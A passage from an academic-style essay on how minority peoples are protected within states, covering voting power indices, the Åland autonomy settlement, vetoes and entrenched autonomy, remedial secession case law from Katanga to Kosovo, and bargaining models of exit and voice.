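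| Votes needed | Combinations that can pass a law | Index of the people with 55 seats | With 30 seats | With 15 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 55 alone; 55+30; 55+15; all three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 66 | 55+30; 55+15; all three | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 75 | 55+30; all three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 90 | all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Raising the threshold does not always help the smallest of the three peoples. At 75 votes it is powerless again, because its 15 seats and the largest people's 55 make only 70. At 66 votes, neither of the smaller peoples has a veto. If the people with 30 seats wants to keep using its language in the courts, the other two can vote together to end that use. Each people can block a law by itself only if the threshold is above 85, and parliament would then probably pass very little. The two smaller peoples cannot pass a law together at any of these thresholds.

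The example assumes that each people votes as a block. If the largest people splits into rival parties with 30 and 25 seats, and a law again needs 51 votes, those two parties and the people with 30 seats each have an index of one-third. The people with 15 seats still has an index of zero. A similar split probably explains much of Quebec's influence in Ottawa. But this power lasts only while the majority is divided, and the majority is most likely to unite on the questions that set it against the smaller people.

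New Zealand's figures therefore show that Māori were fairly represented, but not whether they could protect what they cared about. That depended on party politics and on how willing other New Zealanders were to listen.

### Young's case for shared institutions

In *Two Concepts of Self-Determination*, the American philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that a people is self-determining when nobody dominates it, meaning that nobody can interfere with it arbitrarily, without having to take its interests into account. She rejected the common view that a people is self-determining when outsiders leave it alone. For a people that always loses votes, she thought that keeping others out of its affairs was only part of the answer.

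Young starts from the fact that peoples live close together and constantly affect one another. A people that everyone leaves alone may still be dominated by a richer neighbour that controls its water, its jobs or the price of what it sells. It may also harm others. A rule of non-interference would protect a people's decision to dam a river even if the people downstream lost its farms. Young concludes that each people needs its own institutions and a presumption against interference, but also institutions that it shares with the peoples it affects, where they can negotiate and settle disputes. The people downstream would have a say over the dam but no general right to run affairs upstream.

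Cambou uses Young's account to explain why the 2007 Declaration combines autonomy with participation in the state's decisions. Young's account also explains why more local powers would not be enough for many indigenous peoples, since a mine or dam outside their territory can ruin the land inside it.

The difficulty is that shared institutions need a rule for making decisions. If the largest people has 55 of the 100 seats in the institution that governs the river, it can decide what counts as arbitrary interference, and so dominate the others through the body meant to prevent domination. A fixed boundary is cruder, but a small people can at least cite it when others interfere. Young had proposed in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that oppressed groups should have a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as land use on Indian reservations. That helps, but somebody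 still has to decide which policies affect a group directly. Her argument that peoples need both kinds of institution still holds, but it gives them little guidance on how to share power within the shared ones.

### The Åland settlement

The Åland Islands have too few people for any fair distribution of parliamentary seats to protect them. Their roughly 30,000 inhabitants elect one of the 200 members of Finland's parliament and can be outvoted by more than five million other Finns. They have kept their language and their own legislature for a century because of an autonomy arrangement within Finland that they did not want.

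The Åland Islands belonged to Sweden until 1809, when Russia took them together with Finland. As Finland moved towards independence in 1917, the islanders, who spoke Swedish, began campaigning to rejoin Sweden. By June 1919 they had collected more than 9,000 signatures from a population of about 20,000. In May 1920 Finland's parliament passed a law offering them autonomy. The government promised as much freedom as a province could have without being a state, but the islands' leaders refused to apply the law. Sweden supported them, and the dispute went to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN.

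The League's commission of jurists found in September 1920 that the League could deal with the case, because Finland had not been a settled state when the islanders began their campaign. Three rapporteurs then visited Stockholm, Helsinki and the islands. *The implementation of an international Decision at the Local Level* (Jansson 2020) summarises their report of April 1921. The rapporteurs considered Finland's sovereignty incontestable and the islanders only "a small fraction of the Finnish nation". But they thought the islanders had good reason to fear that Finnish speakers would gradually submerge them, and that Finland should give them guarantees. They mentioned separation only as a last resort.

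On 24 June 1921 the League's Council gave the islands to Finland on these terms, and three days later it approved an agreement between Finland and Sweden on the details. Schools would teach in Swedish. Newcomers would have to live on the islands for five years before voting in local and provincial elections. When an outsider bought land, islanders or their local authorities could buy it from the outsider at a fair price. Finland's president would choose the governor in agreement with the speaker of Åland's assembly, or from five candidates named by the assembly if the two could not agree. A separate treaty made the islands neutral and banned fortifications there.

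The Council promised to "watch over" the guarantees. Åland's assembly could complain to the Council, which would consult the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, on legal questions. Spiliopoulou Åkermark points out in *International guarantees for territorial autonomies* (2025) that this gave the assembly a standing as a public body that most minorities under the League did not have. Finland's envoy, Carl Enckell, had opposed the right to complain, arguing that the autonomy law was already safe because nobody could change it without the islanders' consent.

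Enckell was largely right about which safeguard would matter. Åland's assembly never used its right to complain to the League, despite having many grievances. The negotiators had meant to keep land in the islanders' hands but required buyers only to be "legally domiciled" on Åland. The islanders said Sweden's negotiator had intended a five-year residence requirement and had misunderstood the Finnish legal term. Finland's parliament rejected their petitions throughout the 1920s because Finnish law followed the agreement's wording. Jansson thinks the assembly probably expected to lose before the League for the same reason. Any complaint would also have had to pass through the Finnish government.

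The islanders got their five-year land rule in 1939, when Finland wanted them to accept military service. Their assembly approved the rule and rejected military service. Jansson argues more generally that the settlement survived because of politics in the surrounding states and because Åland was too small and weak to overturn it, not because of its design. The League's other autonomous territories support her argument. Danzig and Memel also had international guarantees, often with more elaborate supervision, and neither arrangement outlived the League.

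The League dissolved in 1946, and the UN did not take over its supervision of Åland. Spiliopoulou Åkermark describes the guarantees as "frozen": Finland's obligations remain, but the islanders have lost their route for complaints. They can still send reports to human rights bodies, as Åland's government did in 2018 when it complained that health workers lacked medical guidelines in Swedish. Finland's ombudsman had agreed that the law required translations, but the responsible authorities had not produced them. Åland controlled its schools and land but still relied on the central government for this service, which is the kind of dependence Young had in mind.

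Åland's autonomy otherwise works well. The Finnish Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee (2026), in *Utlåtande GrUU 41/2026 rd*, confirmed that neither the state nor Åland can legislate on matters that belong to the other. Parliament therefore could not extend a tax-sharing scheme for coastal municipalities to municipalities in Åland.

Improving the arrangement has proved difficult. Finland appointed a committee to reform the Autonomy Act in 2013, and a later working group set out its proposal for a new Act in the Ministry of Justice's *Reform of the Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (2026). The new Act was due to take effect in January 2028. In August 2026 Finland's Ministry of Finance (2026) opposed the draft in its existing form, mainly because of its financial provisions, its handling of disagreements over EU decisions and the funding of new municipal tasks. Ålands Framtid (2026), a party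 that favours independence for the islands, complained that fifteen years of work had added nothing of substance. It insisted that Finland keep its old promise that Åland could develop as far as possible without becoming a state.

### Vetoes, reserved powers and entrenched autonomy

A *veto* lets a people's representatives block a decision of the central government, however few seats they hold. It can cover matters that no region could manage alone, such as the language of the army or the route of a pipeline. But a veto can only preserve existing arrangements. If the courts do not use a people's language, that people cannot change this by blocking new laws, and another people's veto may prevent the reform it needs.

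A group can also use a veto to extract unrelated concessions. Under Cyprus's constitution of 1960, Turkish Cypriots held 15 of the 50 seats in parliament, and tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek and Turkish Cypriot members. In 1961 the Turkish Cypriot members blocked tax legislation, partly because they thought the Greek Cypriots were delaying the fulfillment of other promises in the constitution. The shared government collapsed amid violence at the end of 1963. The veto contributed by giving each side a new reason to regard the other as an obstacle, though it was far from the only cause. A narrower veto, such as indigenous peoples' power to refuse relocation, does less damage because it applies only where one people clearly bears most of the burden.

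*Reserved powers* give a people's own institutions the sole right to legislate on certain subjects. They let a people pass laws as well as block them, which no voting threshold in the example above could do for the smaller peoples. They work best when the people lives together in one territory and the subject mainly concerns its own members, as schooling does. They are much less useful when the people is scattered across a country or the subject also affects outsiders, as control of a river does.

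Some of the burden of autonomy falls on people in the territory who do not belong to its majority. Newcomers to Åland had to wait five years before they could vote in local elections. In 1922 several members of the assembly wanted the power to stop even private schools from teaching in Finnish, but the guarantees did not allow such a ban. A people that has been a minority can treat its own minorities badly, so reserved powers need limits that protect individuals.

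Central governments can also take reserved powers back. *Entrenched autonomy* prevents this by requiring the people's consent to any change. To change Åland's autonomy, Finland's parliament must follow the procedure for amending the constitution, and Åland's assembly must agree, which has required a two-thirds majority since 1993. This is probably the islanders' strongest legal protection and the best replacement for the international supervision they lost. But it also lets Finland veto any improvement they want. They waited seventeen years for their residence rule on land and have now waited more than a decade for a new Autonomy Act.

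This lock places little burden on Finland, because 30,000 islanders can block changes to only a small part of its law. A people making up 30 per cent of a state, with powers over tax and natural resources, would burden everyone else much more if it refused to renegotiate. For such a people, entrenching a short list of essential powers and leaving the rest open to revision after a set period may be better for both sides.

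Even when a people's powers are entrenched, someone has to decide where they end. Finland's president, after consulting the country's Supreme Court, can veto an Åland law that exceeds the assembly's powers. Between 1922 and 1951 presidents vetoed nearly a fifth of Åland's laws, and in 1924 almost half. Some of those laws may well have exceeded the assembly's powers, but the officials who decided this all belonged to the Finnish state, which was a party to the dispute. Åland's politicians have repeatedly asked for an international body to take the League's place. Although the islanders cannot bring a proposal to the UN General Assembly themselves, Rainer Hofmann, a law professor who advised Åland's government in 2023, thought the UN body could revive the old procedure if Finland, Sweden or perhaps another member state proposed it.

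## Whether a people shut out of government may leave

Åland's autonomy has lasted because Finland has respected it. Other governments have abolished regional parliaments, kept a people out of office and used force against its protests. According to the theory of remedial secession, a people in that position may leave as a last resort, even without the state's consent. Between 1995 and 2010 several courts and one human rights commission considered the theory, and none upheld a claim based on it, though it has considerable support among scholars and obvious moral appeal.

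### The conditions for leaving

Most versions of the theory set three conditions for secession. The group must be a people, normally with a territory of its own. The state must have gravely abused it or excluded it from government. The people must also have tried the remedies available inside the state, including negotiation, without success.

If the theory requires either abuse or exclusion, a people with no vote may leave even though nobody is killing its members. If it requires both, a government can torture a people's members and still keep its territory, as long as it lets them sit in parliament.

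The idea of separation as a last resort goes back to the Åland dispute. In their 1921 report to the League of Nations, three rapporteurs rejected a general right to leave because it would "inaugurate anarchy in international life". But they accepted separation as an "altogether exceptional solution" where a state "lacks either the will or the power" to give a minority just and effective guarantees.

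This is a lower threshold than most later ones. A state could fall short of it without persecuting anyone, by being too weak to protect the minority. The rapporteurs looked for persecution and noted that the islanders' leaders could offer only "insignificant reproaches" against Finland. But they wrote that they would have considered giving the islands to Sweden if nothing else could have saved the Swedish language there. They decided against it because they trusted Finland's guarantees.

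The rapporteurs were recommending a political settlement and did not think self-determination was a rule of international law. Their remark is therefore weak authority for a legal right, though later lawyers have often treated it as the beginning of one.

### Katanga and the Southern Cameroons

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a 1981 treaty, looks more favourable to secession than the UN texts. Under article 20, "colonised or oppressed peoples" may free themselves from domination by any means that the international community recognises. The word "oppressed" seems to extend this right beyond colonies. But the commission that monitors the treaty has interpreted it cautiously.

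In *Katangese Peoples' Congress v. Zaire*, the leader of a separatist movement asked the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights to recognise the independence of Katanga, a mining province of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. He filed the complaint in 1992 and alleged no violation except the denial of self-determination. The Commission rejected it in 1995, in a decision about a page long. It accepted that self-determination could take many forms, including independence, federalism and local government. But it held that Katanga had to use a form compatible with Zaire's territorial integrity, because there was no evidence that Katangese people were denied a part in government or suffered human rights violations grave enough to call that integrity into question.

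The Commission did not say what would follow if there were such evidence. Lawyers who find a right to secede in this decision have to infer it, as others do from the safeguard clause. The Commission also did not decide whether abuse or exclusion alone would be enough, since it found neither.

Its next case was much stronger. The Southern Cameroons, a territory that Britain had administered for the UN, joined French-speaking Cameroon in a federation in 1961, and the federation became a unitary state in 1972. In May 2009 the Commission ruled on a complaint by people from the territory in *Gunme v. Cameroon* (African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, 2022).

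Cameroon argued that the Southern Cameroonians were not a people because they shared only a British colonial heritage, not an ethnic origin. The Commission disagreed, finding that they had a common history, language, territory and political outlook and, more importantly, that they regarded themselves as a people. It held that outsiders were free to recognise such an identity "but not to deny it".

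The Commission also found that the authorities had tortured detainees and held people for months without trial, and that military courts in French-speaking cities had tried civilians, some without interpreters. Cameroon admitted that its forces had used excessive force against demonstrators and that people had died. It had also moved businesses and public projects to the French-speaking part of the country, which harmed the economy of the Southern Cameroons. Cameroon justified moving a seaport from Limbe to Douala on security grounds, but the Commission thought officials could have monitored traffic just as well at Limbe.

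None of this gave the Southern Cameroonians a right to leave. Citing the Katanga case, the Commission required violations grave enough to call territorial integrity into question, "coupled with" the denial of the right to take part in government. It presented this as a quotation, but the words "coupled with" do not appear in the 1995 Katanga decision. Cameroon had argued for a test that combined the two.

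The claim then failed on participation. The complainants said their people held 20 per cent of the seats in the National Assembly and deserved 22 per cent. The Commission agreed with Cameroon that 20 per cent was not tokenism, and pointed out that an opposition party represented the region.

That answered the complaint about numbers, but the Commission recognised that the complainants mainly objected to their unequal status in national decisions. It also recognised that Cameroon's new constitution had ignored the demands of two English-speaking conferences in 1993 and 1994. But under the Commission's test, a people whose representatives are seated by the government gains no right to leave, even if the government keeps outvoting those representatives and abuses the people they represent.

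It is doubtful whether anyone could pass this test. Elsewhere in the decision, the Commission wrote that it could not "envisage, condone or encourage secession" and that the Charter does not recognise secession as a form of self-determination. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier decision on Katanga, where it listed independence first among the forms of self-determination.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights told Cameroon to end discrimination, provide interpreters, reform the body that appoints judges and open a dialogue with the two main separatist organisations. It told those organisations to become political parties and "abandon secessionism". The dialogue did not settle the dispute. In February 2017 Southern Cameroonians lodged a new complaint with the Commission, *Divine Chi and 74 Others v. Cameroon*, and by the end of that year separatists were fighting the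 army.

### Northern Cyprus

In *Loizidou v Turkey* (1996), a Greek Cypriot complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Turkish troops were keeping her from her property in northern Cyprus, which Turkey had invaded in 1974. Turkey denied responsibility, arguing that the Turkish Cypriots had exercised their right to self-determination by founding an independent state, the "Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus", which no other state recognised. The Court held Turkey responsible without ruling on that argument.

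Two of the judges, Wildhaber and Ryssdal (1996), did address the question in *Case of Loizidou v. Turkey*. They wrote that a consensus "seemed to emerge" that peoples outside the colonies could exercise self-determination if their human rights were consistently and flagrantly violated, or if they had no representation, or far too little, in an undemocratic and discriminatory system. Unlike the African Commission, they did not require both. But they added the qualification "if this description is correct", and did not say whether a people in either situation could choose independence.

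Wildhaber and Ryssdal's reason for rejecting the Turkish Cypriot claim is more useful. The Turkish Cypriots' 1985 constitution denied the Greek Cypriots in the north the self-determination that the Turkish Cypriots claimed for themselves. Wildhaber and Ryssdal concluded that nobody could rely on the modern right unless it served the rights and democracy "of all persons and groups involved". A people that leaves because it was shut out of government should not be free to exclude others.

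The Turkish Cypriots were a minority in Cyprus as a whole and became the majority in the north after the invasion, when Greek Cypriots fled south and Turkish Cypriots moved north. Letting that majority choose independence would have rewarded the displacement that created it.

### Kosovo before the International Court

Alain Pellet's *Kosovo-The Questions Not Asked* describes how Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, lost the autonomy it had held within Yugoslavia. In March 1989 Serbia forced Kosovo's assembly to approve the end of the province's autonomy. In 1990 it suspended the assembly and abolished Kosovo's constitutional court. Serbian authorities dismissed Albanians from their jobs and replaced them with Serbs, and tortured and mistreated other Albanians. By the late 1990s, Serbian and Yugoslav forces were using indiscriminate force that killed many civilians. Pellet, who had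 been France's counsel in the Kosovo case but was giving his own opinion, thought these facts appeared to justify secession.

After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, the UN took over the government of Kosovo, which legally remained part of Yugoslavia. Talks on its future began in February 2006. A year later, the UN's envoy, former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, reported that the chance of an agreement was "exhausted" and recommended independence under international supervision. The Security Council could not agree on his proposal, and further talks failed because neither side would yield on sovereignty. On 17 February 2008, 109 of the 120 members of Kosovo's assembly declared independence. The ten Serb members and one from the small Gorani community stayed away.

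Kosovo had suffered both abuse and exclusion, and a UN envoy had found that negotiation had failed. Its case is weakest on timing, because when it declared independence, Serbia had not governed it for almost nine years and Slobodan Milošević, the president responsible for the repression, had been out of power since 2000. If secession is a way to stop abuse, Kosovo's came too late. Its supporters can reply that a people need not return to a state that recently tried to destroy it, even under a better government. That is reasonable, but it makes the right to secede depend on whether the people can ever trust the state again, which is much harder to prove than that a massacre took place.

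At Serbia's request, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was lawful. In *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010), the court found that general international law does not prohibit such declarations. It held that the principle of territorial integrity governs relations between states. The Security Council had condemned declarations in Rhodesia, northern Cyprus and the Serb part of Bosnia because they were connected with unlawful force or other grave violations, not because they were unilateral.

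In its Kosovo opinion, the International Court of Justice noted that the participating states held "radically different views" on remedial secession. It said it did not need to decide the issue, because the General Assembly had asked only about the declaration of independence. Pellet thinks the Court was right to keep to the question, and that Serbia had worded it badly. Serbia probably hoped that a narrow question would avoid a debate about secession.

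Some judges gave their views separately. Anderson (2016), in *A Post-Millennial Inquiry into the United Nations Law of Self-Determination*, cites Abdulqawi Yusuf and Antônio Cançado Trindade in favour of a right to leave in exceptional cases, and Abdul Koroma against it. Yusuf described a state that both denies a people internal self-determination and persecutes them, which is closer to the African Commission's combined test than to the alternatives in Loizidou.

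### How states divided

The governments' arguments in the case are the best available evidence of what states believe the law is. Simone van den Driest sorted them in *Remedial Secession* (2013) as follows.

| Position on remedial secession | States |
|---|---|
| A right exists | Albania, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Jordan, Netherlands, Poland, Russia, Slovenia, Switzerland |
| No right exists | Belarus, Cyprus, Norway, Romania, Serbia, Slovakia, Spain, Azerbaijan, China, Iran, Japan, Vietnam, Egypt, Libya, Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Venezuela |
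| International law is neutral | Czech Republic, France, United Kingdom, United States |

She counts the neutral states as implicitly rejecting the right, because a law that neither permits nor forbids secession gives nobody a right to it. By that count, 22 states reject the right and 11 support it. Her classification can be disputed, since Pellet cites Romania's statement as support for a remedial right.

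Only eight of the eleven supporters argued that Kosovo had lawfully used such a right. Russia accepted the right in principle but opposed Kosovo's independence. Japan and Norway recognised Kosovo while denying that any people had a right to leave. The International Court observed that nearly all participants who relied on self-determination or remedial secession did so only as a secondary argument.

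Governments offered even less legal argument in their statements recognising Kosovo. Van den Driest found that they mostly cited regional stability and the failure of talks. A few mentioned self-determination, but none claimed that Kosovo had a right to remedial secession. Many called the case unique. The United States said that Kosovo "cannot be seen as a precedent for any other situation". By December 2012, 96 states had recognised Kosovo and about as many had not.

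### What happened to other peoples

Bangladesh fits the theory at least as well as Kosovo. In December 1970 the main party of East Pakistan, where most Pakistanis lived, won an outright majority in the national parliament. The military government shut East Pakistan out of government by postponing the parliament's opening. Talks broke down, and in March 1971 the army began killing civilians on a large scale. Millions fled to India.

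Other states did not treat this as giving East Pakistan a right to leave. When India invaded in December 1971, the General Assembly called for a ceasefire and for both armies to withdraw. Bangladesh became independent because India won the war. Many states recognised the new country over the following months, but van den Driest found that they had not based their recognition on a remedial right to secede.

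She reaches the same conclusion about Croatia, where Yugoslav forces had committed grave abuses. European governments recognised Croatia because they thought Yugoslavia had already broken up. She excludes Eritrea, the Baltic states and the other former Soviet republics because their secessions were not unilateral, and has doubts about Slovenia for a similar reason.

Other peoples that suffered as badly have failed to gain independence. Biafra declared independence from Nigeria in 1967, after mobs had massacred thousands of Igbo, Biafra's main ethnic group. Only five states recognised it, and Nigeria reconquered it in 1970. Iraqi Kurds suffered mass killing and chemical attacks in 1988, but hardly any government supported their independence then. By the time they voted overwhelmingly for independence in 2017, they had autonomy and a share in Iraq's government, and no state recognised the result.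 These outcomes depended much more on armies and allies than on how badly the state had treated each people.

Van den Driest concludes that no right to remedial secession exists in customary law, though one may emerge. She finds neither consistent state practice nor a general belief that the law gives such a right. She sets a high threshold because the right would affect states' sovereignty. Pellet accepts the right but admits he knows of "no clear and undisputable precedent". Jure Vidmar, in *Remedial secession in international law*, finds the doctrine's theoretical basis weak and concludes that secession is never an entitlement.

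Anderson disagrees, arguing that customary law already gives a right to leave to peoples that suffer deliberate, sustained and systematic abuse of the most extreme kind, such as ethnic cleansing, mass killing or genocide. He relies heavily on General Assembly resolutions, which he treats as evidence of both state practice and consensus. He expects the right to extend next to political, cultural or racial discrimination. He thinks that much later, as more states become liberal democracies, liberal principles will also justify secession, in addition to the need to remedy abuse.

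Van den Driest has the better argument about the present law. One of the resolutions Anderson uses is the 1970 Declaration, and states accepted it partly because its wording was obscure. When those states had to take a position on Kosovo, most of them denied that the right exists.

Their disagreement also matters less for exclusion than it first appears, because even under Anderson's version of current law, a people that is shut out of government but not facing mass violence has no right to leave. The claim that exclusion alone gives a people that right rests mainly on cautious remarks by the Canadian Supreme Court and two European judges.

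Later work has not changed this much. Torroja argues that scholars now describe secession as an exception to territorial integrity, although states never agreed to such an exception. She notes that Dire Tladi, a rapporteur for the UN's International Law Commission, also avoided the question in 2019. The International Court's important July 2024 opinion on Palestinian self-determination concerned foreign occupation, not secession from an ordinary state. *Remedial Secession After the Cold War* argues that a right to secede has been emerging through Timor-Leste, Kosovo and Iraqi Kurdistan. But Timor-Leste already had a right to independence because it was a Portuguese colony that Indonesia had occupied, and Iraqi Kurdistan never became independent.

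### Wronged peoples and willing majorities

The moral case does not depend on what states have accepted. Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, argued in *Theories of Secession* (1997) that a group has a general right to secede only as a remedy for serious injustice, such as large-scale violations of its members' human rights or the unjust seizure of its territory. He compared this to the right of revolution. A people oppressed in one region may be unable to overthrow the national government, but it can try to escape that government's rule. He later added a state's persistent violation of an autonomy agreement as a ground for secession. Under that addition, Serbia's abolition of Kosovo's autonomy could count as a ground even before the worst of the killing began.

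Buchanan's limit applies to secession without the state's consent; he did not object to secession by agreement or under a constitution. He defended the limit partly by its effects. If only unjust states risk losing territory, every state has a reason to treat its peoples well and can grant them autonomy without fear. But if any region may leave by majority vote, a government has reason to avoid creating regional institutions that could organise the vote.

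Pavlović, Pavković and Đurković (2025), in *Nations, corrective justice and state creation*, dispute the premise that secession is a suitable way to correct injustice. They identify five problems with remedial theories and think that the most important remain unsolved. The Åland case supports their objection. The rapporteurs feared that separating some 25,000 islanders would expose about 350,000 other Swedish speakers in Finland to the majority's anger. Secession can also leave victims of abuse outside the new state and bring people who did nothing wrong under a government they do not want.

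Buchanan's theory holds up better against this objection if secession is meant to protect people rather than compensate them. A new border can put a population beyond the reach of an army that is killing it, even if it does not repair past wrongs or help everyone. But this defence is weaker when someone else has ended the danger, as in Kosovo.

Harry Beran, in *A Liberal Theory of Secession* (1984), thought that people should not have to prove an injustice to secede. He held that political association should be voluntary, so a majority in a territory may normally take it out of the state, with exceptions such as when the new state would oppress its own minorities. But voting cannot settle who should vote. Before the 1995 referendum in Quebec, the Crees held their own vote, and about 96 per cent wanted to stay in Canada. Beran would let such groups use the same right against the seceding territory.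 This works if they live together in a separate area, but not if two peoples live in the same streets. His theory also gives a majority a reason to drive others out before the vote.

Christopher Heath Wellman, in *A Theory of Secession* (2005), gives more weight to whether a state can govern. He would let a group leave if both the new state and what remains of the old one could maintain order, protect rights and perform the other basic functions of government. This excludes very small or chaotic secessions, but it gives a government a perverse reason to keep its regions dependent. A province that runs its own courts, taxes and police has a stronger claim to a right to leave, so a government that wanted to keep the province could underfund those institutions or never create them.

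Beran's and Wellman's theories are easier to apply than Buchanan's. An outsider can count a majority and estimate whether a region could govern itself. Buchanan's theory requires somebody to find a government guilty of serious injustice and to decide that only secession would remedy it.

### The missing judge

No standing body decides whether a people shut out of government may leave. A people cannot bring a claim to the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to its cases and only UN organs and agencies can ask it for advice. The Security Council can act, but any of its five permanent members can block it, as the dispute over Kosovo showed. Groups can complain to the African Commission, but it issues only recommendations and considers itself bound to uphold the territorial integrity of the states it judges. Weldehaimanot's discussion of the Southern Cameroons case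 draws on Buchanan's criticism that international law gives too little institutional support to self-determination short of independence.

The state and its foreign rivals therefore decide for themselves whether the state has forfeited a province. The state's own government will rarely decide that it has, but a foreign power may readily do so when the loss would weaken a rival, as India had reason to do in 1971. In March 2014 Crimea's parliament cited the International Court's Kosovo opinion when it declared independence from Ukraine. Russia, whose troops already controlled the peninsula, recognised and annexed it within days. Even the Åland rapporteurs were not wholly detached, since they counted Finland's value as a barrier against Bolshevism among the reasons for letting it keep the islands.

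Without a judge to rule on claims to secede, governments can meet the conditions for keeping a territory in easier ways than treating its people fairly. Under the African Commission's test, a government can give a people enough seats to count as represented and still abuse them. It can also keep negotiating without intending to agree, because a people cannot easily show that it has exhausted its remedies while talks continue. Keeping out journalists and foreign monitors makes the abuse harder to prove.

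Separatists face the opposite temptations. If participation in government defeats their claim, they have a reason to boycott elections and to treat members of their people who take office as traitors. If they need evidence of abuse, they may gain from provoking it. The political scientist Alan Kuperman has argued that Kosovo's guerrillas attacked Serbian forces because they expected retaliation against civilians to bring in NATO. His argument suggests that the prospect of foreign support can make a conflict more violent, though it does not excuse the retaliation or explain the repression in the years before the guerrillas became active.

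Foreign support can affect the talks too. By 2007 Kosovo's leaders had good reason to expect American recognition if no agreement came, while Serbia could count on Russia's veto, so neither had much incentive to compromise. Ahtisaari may have been right that further talks were useless, but outside powers had helped make them useless.

Peaceful movements also had little in the record to encourage them. For most of the 1990s, Kosovo's Albanians answered Serbian rule with boycotts, unofficial elections and schools in private homes. The 1995 Dayton agreement, which ended the war in neighbouring Bosnia, did nothing for them. Foreign governments made Kosovo's status a priority only after fighting began in Kosovo itself.

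## What a people loses when it cannot leave

A people can benefit from being able to leave a state even if it never does. A government that could lose a region has a reason to listen to it, while a people that has to stay depends on its votes, its legal guarantees and the government's goodwill. How much a people loses when it cannot leave depends on how well those protections work on their own.

### Exit and voice

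In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation is getting worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it from inside, which he called voice. A firm pays more attention to complaints from customers who could go elsewhere, so the chance to leave can strengthen voice. But the customers who care most about quality are often the first to go, and those who remain complain less. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The shippers who minded most had switched to lorries, and the railway's managers could rely on public money to cover their losses.

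Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, found that exit can either restrain governments or relieve pressure on them. Montesquieu had welcomed the bill of exchange because it let merchants move their wealth abroad unseen, which made it harder for rulers to seize. Mass emigration in the nineteenth century, by contrast, relieved pressure on governments, as many of Europe's likely socialists and reformers sailed for America. A study of Italy before the First World War found fewer socialist votes where more people had emigrated. Hirschman suspected that some governments could safely extend the vote because so many discontented people had left.

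Governments also respond to emigration very differently. In the late 1950s, about 15 in every thousand Irish people left each year, and the political parties responded by accepting a national economic plan. East Germany responded to its own emigration by building the Berlin Wall. In a 1993 article, Hirschman wrote that exit and voice had reinforced each other there in 1989, when the flight of thousands through Hungary encouraged those who stayed to demonstrate.

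In all these cases individuals or their money left. Secession, which Hirschman set aside in his 1978 essay, works differently because a people that secedes takes its critics with it. Emigration leaves a people with fewer active members, but secession reduces the voice of those left behind in the old state, such as the Swedish speakers on the Finnish mainland whom the League's rapporteurs worried about when they considered Åland.

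Preparing to leave can still weaken a people's voice. Kosovo's Albanians, for example, boycotted Serbia's 1992 presidential election, when Milošević faced a serious challenger whom their votes might have helped.

Hirschman also thought that people who cannot leave may put more effort into voice. In the largest capitalist countries, he argued, the owners of capital have nowhere better to take it, so they accept some reforms and try to shape public opinion and policy. A small people that cannot leave has the same motive to make itself heard, but far fewer means than the owners of capital, who have money to spend on persuasion.

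### A bargain with and without exit

Suppose a people and the rest of its state produce 100 together, in money or anything else they can divide. Apart, the people would have 30 and the rest 50, so staying together is worth an extra 20. The 30 and 50 are their *outside options*, meaning what each side would have if it left or if they reached no agreement. If each side gets the value of its outside option and they split the extra 20 equally, the people receives 40 and the rest 60.

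Now suppose that the people cannot leave. If the two sides disagree, the union continues on the central government's terms, and the centre can hold the people to 10 while keeping 70. Disagreement still wastes 20, which an agreement would save. Splitting that 20 equally adds 10 to each side, so the people gets 20 and the centre gets 80. The people has lost half its income, although the union is as productive as before.

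With an equal split of the gain, the people's share is

50 + (people's outside option − rest's outside option) ÷ 2.

The ban on leaving hurts the people in two ways. It lowers what they would get without an agreement from 30 to 10, and it raises what the other side would get from 50 to 70.

A guarantee inside the union can undo this. Suppose a court can ensure that the people still gets 30 and the rest gets 50 whenever the two sides disagree. The split is again 40 and 60, and the people bargains as well as if it could leave. But if the centre can ignore the court, the outside options are still 10 and 70, and the people gets 20 regardless of the constitution. If both sides expect the court to succeed half the time, the people gets between 20 and 40.

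| Situation | Outside options (people, rest) | Equal split of the gain | The centre makes one final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people may leave | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 30, 70 |
| It may not leave and has no guarantee | 10, 70 | 20, 80 | 10, 90 |
| It has a guarantee that always holds | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 30, 70 |
| It has a guarantee that holds half the time | 20, 60 on average | 30, 70 | 20, 80 |
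| It has a guarantee that the centre can ignore | 10, 70 | 20, 80 | 10, 90 |

In bargaining, a floor can replace exit only if it is enforceable. In the last column, the equal split is replaced by a single offer from the centre, which gives the people just enough to make it accept. The people does worse in every row, but an enforceable floor is still worth 20 to it.

The floor also has to limit what the centre can keep during a dispute. If the court secured 30 for the people but let the centre keep 60, splitting the remaining 10 equally would give the people 35 and the centre 65. A people may want a veto as well as a protected budget partly because a veto makes deadlock worse for the centre.

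The example assumes that each side acts as one, that both know all the figures, that they always reach a deal and that leaving costs nothing. If secession cost the people 15, its outside option would fall to 15 and its share to 32.5, and a people that would have less than 10 on its own would gain nothing from being allowed to leave. Some things cannot be divided or traded. A people may refuse any sum for its language or burial grounds, and the figures do not apply to those.

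Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025), in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, reach a similar result in a model where the bargaining never ends. Two states decide whether to form a federation. In each period one of them holds the majority and proposes how to divide what they produce. The other can accept or refuse, and refusal causes a deadlock that hurts both. If the constitution allows it, the weaker state can also secede at some loss.

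Suppose the figures are again 30, 50 and 100, and each state loses 20 from deadlock. By their formulas, the weaker state will join a federation without an exit right only if the stronger one holds the majority no more than two-thirds of the time. If the weaker state could secede at a loss of 5, it would join even if the stronger one held the majority eight-ninths of the time. It never secedes, because the stronger state offers it enough to stay. If the two hold power about equally often, the exit right makes no difference, since the weaker state would rather wait for its turn in power.

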